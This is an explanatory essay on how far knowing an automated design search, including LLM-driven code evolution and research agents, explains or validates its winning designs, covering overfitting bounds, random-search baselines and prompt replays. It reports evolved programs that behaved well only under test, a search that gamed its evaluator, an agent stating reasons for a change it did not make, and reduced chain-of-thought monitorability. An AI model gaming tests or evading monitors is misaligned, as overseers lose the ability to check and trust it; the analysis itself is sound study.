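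Real and colleagues offered an explanation for why the search worked. A network can score well in a single training run by luck. If the program removed the worst member each time, a lucky network could stay and produce children indefinitely. The program instead removes the oldest member, so an architecture can last only if its descendants also train well. This explains why the removal rule might help, but not what the winning cell does with an image.

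Yao Shu and colleagues came closer to a mechanism explanation in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2020). They compared AmoebaNet with cells from several other searches and found that all tended to be wide and shallow, with many operations side by side and few in sequence. Such cells train faster because their error surface is smoother, but they do not necessarily classify new images better. In Sober's terms, the searches selected accurate architectures, but partly for how fast they trained, since each candidate got only a short time to train. This helps to explain why such cells win, but not each choice of operation in AmoebaNet-A.

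### Three things that "known" can mean

People may call a search known because its rule is written down, because its run was recorded, or because they understand its dynamics, meaning they can roughly predict how it will behave. They can have the rule and the record without understanding the dynamics.

Stein and Raidl give a small example from population biology. The rule replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Ten repetitions give about 0.530 when *x* starts at 0.51, and about 0.996 when it starts at 0.52. Anyone can check every step, but few people could have guessed that such a small change in the starting number would change the result so much.

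Stein and Raidl argue that training a neural network presents a similar difficulty. Even with full access to the training process, researchers often lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to control the result and to foresee its general character without doing the calculation. In one experiment they cite, changing only the range from which researchers drew the starting weights altered the test error by up to 12 per cent. In another, changing the spread of the starting weights determined whether training converged. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that these results prove sensitivity only if such changes count as small.

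Training is harder to explain theoretically because each weight's update depends on all the other weights and then affects their next updates. Researchers have no usable formula for this process in realistic networks, so they generalise from experiments. Stein and Raidl point out that these experiments often focus on performance and sometimes fail to replicate.

Their paper is about training, but evolutionary search also has feedback, because the population determines which children appear and the children then change the population. Thompson had both the rule and a detailed record. Even so, he found that his circuits had become genetically similar before their scores began to rise, contrary to what most people then expected of genetic algorithms.

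A design can be unexplained even when the dynamics of the search that found it are well understood. Random search has no feedback, because each draw is independent of the others, and simple statistics predict its general behaviour. The engineer's winning classifier is still unexplained because its score came from a training run, and people do not understand the dynamics of training.

### When the winner misleads its evaluator

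An evolutionary search can also produce something that looks like deception. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects stories of unexpected results. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space.

Ofria wanted to prevent any mutation from making the organisms copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first but later began to rise. He discovered that the test environment supplied different inputs from the normal one, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs. This let them pass the test and then copy quickly in the normal environment.

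He changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal ones. The organisms then evolved to use the random inputs to switch on their faster behaviour only some of the time. An organism that switched it on half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy itself faster than its rivals later.

No one intended this, and the organisms had no awareness of the test. Mutations arose at random, and the system deleted mutants that were fast in the test but kept those that were fast only elsewhere. It therefore selected for slowness in the test, although Ofria wanted slowness everywhere. Once he found the difference in inputs, the behaviour was easy to explain.

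Lehman and colleagues also describe a search meant to repair a faulty sorting program. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the evaluator counted as sorted. This is reward hacking, which means raising the evaluator's score without doing what people meant the score to measure. A user would notice the empty list immediately. Ofria's organisms are a more worrying example because their behaviour in the test gave no sign of what they would do afterwards.

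Researchers remembered these stories because they were surprising, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such things happen. They do show that a design can behave well in tests and differently in use even if no designer intended it. An engineer who finds such a design has good reason to distrust it, but would need other evidence to conclude that whoever or whatever proposed it had a hidden purpose.

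## What does knowing the search procedure tell us about its result?

Knowing exactly how a search ran can help people judge how far to trust the winning design's score, trace some of the design's features to the way the search scored candidates, and decide whether the result is due to the search method. It does not tell them why the design works.

### How wrong the winning score can be

The best of 1,000 noisy scores is usually too high. The engineer whose program drew 1,000 random settings for her image classifier can calculate a limit on this error because she knows how the program chose them.

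Suppose she scores every trained network on the same *m* test images, which she has drawn independently from the kind of images that the classifier will meet in use. A network's measured accuracy is the share of these *m* images that it classifies correctly, and its true accuracy is the share it would get right among all such images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε for any one network:

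$$P(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

She needs a guarantee for all the networks at once, because she does not know beforehand which one will win. The union bound supplies it: the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For *n* networks, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2*n*e^(−2*m*ε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

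$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy lies within ε of the true one, and that includes the winner's.

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for a single network and 2.3 points for 1,000. If the engineer's winner scored 91.4 per cent on 10,000 images, she can be 95 per cent confident that its true accuracy is between 89.1 and 93.7 per cent. She can also be confident that the winner is at most 4.6 points worse than the network with the highest true accuracy among her 1,000, since both networks' scores could be off by 2.3 points.

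The margin grows slowly as more candidates are tried, because *n* appears inside a logarithm. A million networks would raise it only to 3.0 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses the same two steps and also proves that, in the worst case, no way of estimating the best score can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee covers the trained network, not the six settings. If she retrained with the same settings and a new random seed, she would get a different network, and its accuracy might differ too.

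### Why evolution weakens the bound

The calculation requires that the choice of candidates not depend on the test images. Random search meets this condition, but evolutionary search does not, because it picks parents by their scores on those images. If an evolutionary search has scored 1,000 networks, those networks were not a list fixed in advance, since different test images would have led to different candidates.

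Blum and Hardt show how badly this can go wrong in machine-learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see how well each submission matches hidden labels.

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that get at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Anyone can understand this procedure completely, but its final score does not show how accurate the submission would be on other questions. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these slight advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists would give a final submission that matches about 61 per cent of 4,000 hidden labels but is right only half the time on other questions. For 1,001 submissions fixed in advance, the bound would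 have limited the error to 3.6 percentage points.

A valid bound has to count every candidate the search could have reached, not only those it did reach. Blum and Hardt picture the possibilities as a tree. The first candidate is the root, each possible answer from the evaluator is a branch, and each branch leads to the candidate the search would propose next. If the search program and its random seed are fixed before anyone draws the test examples, so is the whole tree, and the union bound applies to it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a more general version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If *k* bits can describe all the feedback so far, there are at most 2^*k* possible cases, and 2^*k* replaces *n*.

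The simplest evolutionary search keeps one parent and needs only one bit of feedback per step, which is whether the child scored higher than the parent. Over 300 steps, there are 2^300 (about 10^90) possible sequences of feedback. With 10,000 test examples, the score's margin of error is about 10 points.

Most searches use more feedback than that. If each proposal depended on the exact score, which can take 10,001 values, the margin after 300 steps would be 37 points. For a search as long as AmoebaNet's, with 20,000 candidates, even one bit per candidate would give a margin of 83 points. The actual error may be tiny, but these margins can't show that because they are only upper limits.

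### Getting a tighter bound

A search can narrow the margin by using less of the feedback. In a long run, most children fail to improve on the parent, so most answers are "no" and far fewer sequences of answers are likely. If the engineer decides before the run to stop after 300 steps or ten improvements, whichever comes first, about 5 × 10^16 sequences remain and the margin falls from 10 points to 4.6. Choosing the limit afterwards to suit the result would invalidate the calculation.

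Blum and Hardt's Ladder works similarly, showing entrants a new score only when they beat their previous best by a clear margin. This makes the voting trick largely ineffective. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the test set. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that. Otherwise, Thresholdout returns the test result with random noise added.

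People who reuse test sets often overfit to them much less than the theory allows. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking barely changed because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their last best result are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

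*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applied this kind of counting to LLM research agents based on Claude. The agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, and each run ended after 50 attempts or seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the resulting bound has a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper version of the bound gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on five classification tasks. The actual gaps between the validation scores and the scores on a separate set were 0.0 to 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, the agents did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

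An engineer can use this bound without knowing how the language model reaches its proposals. With the model's weights and random seed fixed, a given sequence of answers always leads to the same candidate, and that is enough for the count. The engineer does need to know what information about the test examples could have reached the model, but this kind of process knowledge is much easier to obtain than learning how the model reasoned.

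Bertran and colleagues think that research agents overfit so little because good training strategies are short. They had one agent search with full scores, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the resulting strategy. The description was at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), too short to carry much information about particular validation examples. In 38 of 41 cases the fresh agent came within 5 per cent of the original result or beat it.

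They also tried to make the method fail by giving agents direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents given only a short description could not reproduce any of these 38 results.

Their reassuring results come from one family of models under a neutral prompt. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes agents that choose training data for language models. The agents' strategies improved steadily on the benchmarks used during the search, but the gains varied on benchmarks the search did not use.

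### When the designer may have seen the test

This counting assumes that the test examples can influence the designer only through the feedback. But a language model acting as the designer may have been trained on a public test set, or on papers that report which designs did well on it. In that case, a different test set would have produced a different model, which might have made different proposals from the first step on.

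Nobody can list the proposals such a model might have made. One could instead count every possible setting of its weights, but with billions of weights the margin would be far above 100 points.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) offers a way to judge how much a model has taken from its test data. It imagines an expert referee who fell asleep when the test data was created, and asks how much information the referee would need, on waking, to reconstruct the model. If a short message is enough, the model can't have taken much from the test data. A short message proves much less if the referee is a language model trained on later text. The message might be just "use the usual recipe", but that recipe may be usual because it did well on this test.

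Bertran and colleagues recognise the problem. They give two reasons to think that their agents had not memorised the validation data, though they don't consider the matter settled. The agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, and the fresh agents did worse when the descriptions became very short.

Human researchers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Arora and Zhang describe how researchers copy each other's hyperparameters and code, and so in effect train on the test set unintentionally. The people who choose a search space have read the same papers, so even a random search is not strictly independent of a famous test set if its space contains mainly the kinds of design that did well on that test set.

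Collecting new test examples after the designer has finished avoids all of these problems. The network is then fixed before the examples exist, so *n* = 1 and 10,000 examples give a margin of 1.4 points. This holds whether a person, a random search or a language model designed the network, and whatever the designer had read, so process opacity does not matter for measuring accuracy.

However, a test set is no longer fresh once someone acts on its result. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that search for forecasting methods. If researchers repeatedly check the held-back data and revise the method in response, those data become part of the search.

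The guarantee also holds only for examples of the kind tested. Bertran and colleagues describe a study in which Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Existing models did noticeably worse on the new images, although models that had done better on the old images mostly did better on the new ones too. This suggests that overfitting was not the main cause, and that the new images were somewhat different despite the effort to match them. A new camera or country could make a bigger difference. More test inputs of the same kind would not have exposed Ofria's digital organisms either, because they behaved well on exactly those inputs.

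### Tracing a feature to the search

If people know how a search scored its candidates, they can ask which features that scoring would favour. For example, Shu and colleagues found wide, shallow cells in many searched architectures. Because each candidate got little training, they suspected that the searches favoured cells that learn quickly.

To test this, they took the cell found by DARTS, another well-known search method, and rewired it at random, keeping its operations but changing where each one got its input. The original learned fastest and most steadily, and the variants learned more slowly as they became narrower and deeper. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the narrow variants failed to train. They then kept the wiring and replaced the operations at random. This barely changed the speed of learning, so the earlier differences in speed came from the wiring.

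They also gave a mathematical reason, for simplified cells whose operations are all linear. In a wide cell, each operation works directly on the input. In a narrow cell, the operations form a chain. The limit on how sharply the error surface can bend with respect to one operation's weights is then multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of each earlier operation, which measures roughly how much that operation can stretch its input. If each of these eigenvalues is 1.5, the limit for the fifth operation is about five times as high as in a wide cell, so gradient descent has to take smaller steps.

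To see whether the fast learners were also more accurate, Shu and colleagues trained five well-known architectures and 13 randomly rewired versions of each until they stopped improving. For every architecture except AmoebaNet, some rewired versions were more accurate than the original. They also rewired all five to be as wide and shallow as possible. This lowered the error for all five on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but raised it for all five on a third set of images and for four on CIFAR-10. The differences on CIFAR-10 were below 0.2 points, which chance could produce on 10,000 test images, so the safest conclusion is that extra width and shallowness did not reliably help.

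In this case, knowing the process helped explain the outcome. It suggested a hypothesis about why the winners looked alike, but Shu and colleagues still had to confirm it with experiments on the designs themselves. It also gave engineers a reason to be careful about copying a feature from a winning design, because the feature may only have helped the design do well in a short test.

Biases are harder to trace when a language model proposes the designs. An engineer can read an evolutionary search's mutation rule and work out which changes it makes most often, but she can learn which changes a language model tends to propose only by collecting many of its proposals. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to limit the effect of these biases. In their system, an ordinary algorithm designed to promote variety plans the large changes to an architecture, and the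 language model fills in the remaining details.

### Comparing a search with random search

When an automated search finds a good design, the search method may deserve the credit, or the search space may contain so many good designs that random sampling would have done as well. Anyone who knows the procedure can test this by replacing the component that proposes designs with a random sampler and keeping the search space and computing budget the same.

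By 2019 researchers had published many methods for architecture search but had rarely compared them properly with random search. The paper that introduced the ENAS method compared it with a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper used eight for one task and 24 for another. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested random search more fairly.

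They tried two versions. The first used early stopping. It trained many random architectures for a short time, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and so on. With about the same computing time as DARTS, it evaluated more than 300 architectures for a language task and more than 700 for CIFAR-10. The second version trained one set of weights shared by all the architectures and used them to score thousands of random architectures with little computation.

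The language task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
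| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| ENAS | 56.3 | 2.89 (best single network) |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76 |

Random search with shared weights had the best perplexity of any architecture search up to then, although a network designed by people did better, at 54.4. On CIFAR-10, DARTS stayed slightly ahead of random search. Most of the apparent advantage of the more sophisticated search methods had come from comparing them with a random search that tried very few architectures.

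The differences between methods were also about as large as the differences between runs of the same method. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best language search with new random seeds, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5. Six runs on CIFAR-10 gave average errors from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent. Li and Talwalkar also found direct evidence that short training can mislead a search. Of four architectures from separate runs of DARTS, the best after 100 rounds of training was the worst after 600.

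Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none was exactly reproducible. Six came with the search code, but none of those six included the random seeds. Outsiders could not reconstruct the runs even though the rules of the searches were public.

People had carefully engineered the search spaces in these experiments, which helps random search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model builds the search space instead. The model designs a network for the task, turns it into a template with up to 20 slots, and writes up to eight alternative parts for each slot. A conventional search, without a language model, then looks for the best combination of parts.

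The full system beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, though Jeong and colleagues report only one run for most tasks. The language model's best design, before any conventional search, already beat the published results on 10. The conventional search often improved on that design. On a task that uses images projected onto a sphere, it cut the error from 45.1 to 38.7 per cent.

The language model's own design therefore accounts for much of this system's success. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, people built the search space and could explain why they included each operation, but in this system the language model also built the space. The run record can show which parts the search selected, but not why the model included those parts and left out others.

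## What is hidden when the designer is a language model?

When a language model proposes the designs, people can read nearly everything about the search except how the model arrives at its proposals. How much this leaves unexplained depends on how much the model contributes to the result.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve is a code evolution system from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. They also used it to speed up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

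The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any candidate program and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps.

1. Pick a parent program, and a few others as inspiration, from a database of earlier programs.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which replies with changes to the parent's code.
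4. Apply the changes to get a child program.
5. Run the evaluator on the child.
6. Store the child with its scores.

An engineer with access to the system can trace every step except step 3. She can see which parent the software picked, every word of the prompt and every score. In step 3, the language model in effect gives each possible reply a probability, and the software draws one reply according to those probabilities. She can read the reply but can't tell why the model made it more likely than another.

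Thompson could state the probability that his algorithm would flip a bit, but a language model's probabilities depend on billions of weights and on everything in the prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's changes to code as "intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications" that draw on the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice.

The model's weights stay fixed during the run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that this kind of search uses abilities the model already has, without training it on the problem. Whatever the model adds to the information in the prompt therefore comes from its earlier training, which the run record does not cover.

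Opacity can also extend beyond step 3. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to write some of the prompt's instructions, or to grade programs on qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. An engineer can read the instructions and the grades but can't see why the model produced them.

### Systems that leave more to the model

Google offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service but has not published its code. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* names the system's main parts. Researchers who study code evolution often use open alternatives, such as ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). Anyone can inspect the ordinary code that ShinkaEvolve uses to select parents, reject programs that are too similar to earlier ones, and learn which of several language models to query.

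Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, consists of three files, according to Garry's List: one that prepares the data and never changes, about 630 lines of training code that the agent may edit freely, and a page of instructions from a person. In AlphaEvolve, a program decides which earlier attempts the model sees and which one it should improve, whereas Autoresearch leaves the agent to work out what to try next. More of its search strategy is therefore inside the language model rather than in code that people can read.

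A chart from one autoresearch run shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15, some with a few words of explanation. The note on halving the batch size includes "more steps". This begins to explain the mechanism, because each experiment lasts a fixed time and smaller batches allow more weight updates in that time. Another change lengthened the phase at the end of training when the learning rate falls. Its note, "more cooldown helps", only restates that the score improved.

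### Sending the same prompt again

Anyone with the prompt can sample again from a model's probabilities, even though nobody can read them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four code evolution systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. They chose 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and sent the saved prompt from each to a language model ten more times.

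Nearly all the replies were programs that ran, but almost none were the original program. Their median score was 0.76 times the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The ratio doesn't quite establish this, because the original's parent may already have scored more than 0.76 times what the original did. In that case, a typical reply would have scored lower than the parent.

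The replays show that a winning program is one draw from a wide range of possible replies. They also let an engineer see how typical a proposal was. If nine out of ten replies add weight decay, the model has a strong tendency to add it in response to that prompt, but the engineer still won't know where the tendency comes from.

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model classify every edit, and checked a sample of its labels against a person's. The most common kind of edit changed numbers such as step sizes. Edits that made a program faster, changed its structure or added an external software library were more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

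In another test, they took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and let a conventional optimiser adjust the numbers, with only 24 evaluations per program. They compared 15 of the adjusted programs with the final winner of the same run, and 13 were at least as good. On these tasks, the later part of the search mostly achieved what a conventional optimiser could have done by adjusting the numbers in an earlier program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly warns that an AlphaEvolve run may keep raising its score slightly by chance without making real progress.

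### Replacing the loop with plain sampling

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) went further and removed most of the loop, comparing ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods.

- Random sampling sends the same prompt to a language model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three random ones that ran, with their scores, each time it asks for a new program. It starts afresh after ten rounds. It does not favour programs with high scores.

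The comparison tested random sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had $20 per problem to spend on language models. All three used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve's release, so the models could not have memorised its solutions. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. All three tied on two problems.

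| Problem (higher is better) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest total radius | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

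AlphaEvolve's results come from its own paper, and Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve had a much larger budget and more expert advice. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and many of the differences are tiny. The safest reading is that the simple methods are about as good as ShinkaEvolve, not better.

The results were similar in other areas. On ten problems from programming contests, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten Kaggle competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a code evolution system built for such competitions, on six, but random sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. For the Kaggle tasks, the simple methods also needed an extra step in which the model corrected its own errors, because its first attempts almost never ran. Feedback from earlier attempts seems to matter for some tasks.

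**Hints in the prompt.** ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem contains expert advice, such as varying the sizes of the circles and putting larger ones in the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three runs with a prompt that contained very little advice. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the advice had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with advice would succeed one time in five.

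The same advice made both simple methods worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect it was written to prevent the particular mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

**The formulation of the problem.** One of the nine problems is to find a function that minimizes a certain quantity. The evaluator accepted only functions built from the first four terms of a series. Under this restriction, AlphaEvolve and the other three methods lowered the previous best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The methods still had to search for this result, but people had made it possible by changing the formulation. The further gain was about 20 times as large as the original one.

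**Noisy scores.** Gideoni and colleagues also had the systems design agent scaffolds, which are fixed series of calls to a language model for answering a question. The search scored each scaffold on 30 questions from a mathematics competition, asking each question three times. The winning scaffolds scored more than ten percentage points lower on the following year's questions. A hand-written scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, dropped by about five points and scored higher than the winning scaffolds on the new questions.

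The winning scaffolds also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues retested them on the original questions, so much of their advantage had been luck. When the researchers repeated random sampling and retested the most promising scaffolds before choosing one, they found a scaffold that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

### Where the design comes from

Li and Talwalkar made a comparison with random search and attributed much of a good architecture's quality to the search space, which people had built and could explain. Gideoni and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their random sampler is a prompted language model, whose workings nobody can read. The results hardly changed when they kept the model and removed most of the loop around it, which people can largely read.

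An engineer who understands every line of ShinkaEvolve's loop may therefore understand only the part that contributed least. Most of the credit belongs to the language model and to the problem formulation, hints and evaluator that people gave it. Measuring the model's share would require replacing the model while keeping everything else the same. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better with better language models, which suggests that this share is considerable.

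People can still trace part of a design's origin. If the prompt includes a hint to use circles of different sizes and the winning program uses them, the idea may well have come from the prompt. But the model might have used them anyway, and the only way to find out is to run it without the hint.

### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam videos

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, investigated whether research agents choose between architectures or only adjust numerical settings. Two agents, one based on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days to design systems that detect collisions in dashcam videos. Each design consisted of a pretrained network that extracts features from the video frames, a second network that follows these features over time, and training settings such as the learning rate.

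Li, who appears to have developed the software that ran the agents, grouped 838 experiments by architecture. The analysis then measured how much of the variation in scores lay between the groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the score of experiment *i*, *ȳ* is the average of all the scores, and group *g* contains *n*_g experiments with an average score of *ȳ*_g. Differences between architectures accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences within an architecture, such as the learning rate, accounted for 6 per cent. However, the groups were of very different sizes, and with ten experiments from each group, the share due to architecture fell to 50 per cent. Li concludes that the agents engaged in genuine architecture search.

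This doesn't follow, because η² measures how much the architectures differed in quality, not why the agents proposed them. If one pretrained network is much better than the rest, anyone who tries several will get a high η². In Li's second test, which ran 31 experiments on another set of videos, architecture explained 75 per cent of the variation even though a random sampler had chosen the designs.

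Li's comparison with random search is more informative. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, while random designs from the same space had reached 0.965. But Li also gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, which seems to contradict the 0.985.

The project also showed that a run record can list every proposal and score and still be wrong about which designs the software tested. For a time, the software silently ignored the agents' choice of loss function (the formula that measures errors during training). It also averaged the features over time even when an agent had specified a different method. Another bug affected the test data of 8,730 experiments. The agents could not check whether the software carried out their instructions, and people eventually found the bugs.

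### The same chip with and without names

*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) uses a better method. It varies the information available to the model about the problem and measures how the model's results change. The system, AutoTuring, uses an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to choose 15 settings of a chip for AI calculations, such as the number of cores and the size of the memory caches. A simulator estimates how long the chip would take to complete nine matrix multiplications. Researchers could use the same method to study the automatic design of AI architectures or training recipes.

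In some runs the agent saw the real names of the settings. In others it saw only variables called x₀ to x₁₄, each between 0 and 1, and the simulator's measurements had no meaningful labels either. Both kinds of run used the same simulator and the same set of possible chips. If the agent did just as well without the names, it could not have been relying on knowledge of hardware.

Some runs also included a critic, a second agent based on the same model, which reviewed the search so far and suggested where to look next.

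| Agent | Average time of the best chip in each run (microseconds) | Simulator calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| With names | 718.9 | 58 |
| Without names | 819.9 | 194 |
| With names and a critic | 744.2 | 128 |
| Without names, with a critic | 781.0 | 151 |

Without a critic, the agent that was given the settings' names found chips that were 12.3 per cent faster on average, with 70 per cent fewer simulator calls. This is evidence that the meaning of the settings influenced its proposals, which no one could have learned from the log of a single run.

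Sharan and colleagues write that the critic recovered most of the difference for the agent without names, which is true of the best single chip in each condition. On average, though, the gap between the two agents narrowed by 64 microseconds, from 101 to 37, and about 25 of those 64 came from the agent with names doing worse when it had a critic.

There were only five or six runs of each kind, and Sharan and colleagues call the results preliminary. The agent that saw the names had also read the simulator's source code, and its prompt listed a default value for each setting, which the prompt without names did not. Some of its advantage may have come from this extra information rather than from what the model had learned about chips during training. Sharan and colleagues do not claim to have answered the question in their title. They suspect the problem was too easy, since many different chips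 performed almost equally well.

AutoTuring's agent wrote a conventional search program, ran it and improved the program based on the results, rather than choosing every candidate itself. An engineer can read that program and trace how it arrived at a particular chip, but the agent's reasons for writing the program as it did remain hidden.

### Reasons in writing

Unlike a random sampler, a language model can give reasons for its proposals. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a model improving an image classifier writes that a larger network could learn more complex features and that weight decay would help prevent overfitting. It then replaces three blocks of the network with six and sets the weight decay to 0.0001. An engineer can learn from these reasons what the changes are for, but the same reasons would have suited four blocks just as well as six.

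A language model's stated reason for a proposal may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what led the model to that proposal. The model produces both code and explanations by predicting text, which does not guarantee that an explanation has the same cause as the code it accompanies. Its training data also contain standard justifications for almost every common change to a neural network, so it could give equally plausible reasons for adding weight decay and for removing it.

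Whether a stated reason could have affected the design also depends on where it appears in the text. In Novikov and colleagues' example, the reasons come before the code, so they can influence it. In Li's example, the agent lists all the settings of a design and adds its reason at the end. That sentence can't have affected the settings, although it may summarise reasoning the model did earlier.

In Li's example, the agent also calls its proposal a design "with higher dropout" and explains that a dropout rate of 0.3 may reduce overfitting, but the list of settings does not include a dropout rate. Unless Li shortened the list, the agent justified a change that it did not make.

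A long transcript can provide better evidence of whether an agent's stated reasons influenced its design. In one AutoTuring run, the agent wrote that the chip had more cache memory than it needed, and cut the caches to make room for more cores. One of the nine calculations then became slower, and the agent wrote that its hypothesis was false and that the caches were important. The stated reason, the change and the reaction to the result are consistent, which would be surprising if the reason had nothing to do with the change. Sharan and colleagues picked this run because it was easy to read, but report the same patterns in all six runs of its kind.

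An engineer could test this more directly by deleting the sentence about weight decay from the model's reasons before the model writes its code, and repeating this many times. If the model adds weight decay just as often without the sentence, the sentence probably wasn't the cause.

Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers including Jakub Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People or programs reading Astra's chain of thought are therefore less likely to notice misbehaviour.

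The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it is important to develop ways to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

Monitorability differs from faithfulness. A monitor looks for signs of misconduct, while an engineer may only want to know why the dropout rate is 0.07, which OpenAI's tests do not show. But the tests give her a reason not to assume that a more capable model will reveal more about how it reached its proposals.

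New architectures may make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Even an engineer who fully understood such an architecture might find a model built with it more opaque as a designer.

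A person can use a written reason without knowing whether it is faithful. The claim that weight decay prevents overfitting is about the design, so they can test it by removing the weight decay and retraining the network. A faithful reason can also be mistaken. The AutoTuring agent probably did cut the caches because it concluded they were too large, but it was wrong.

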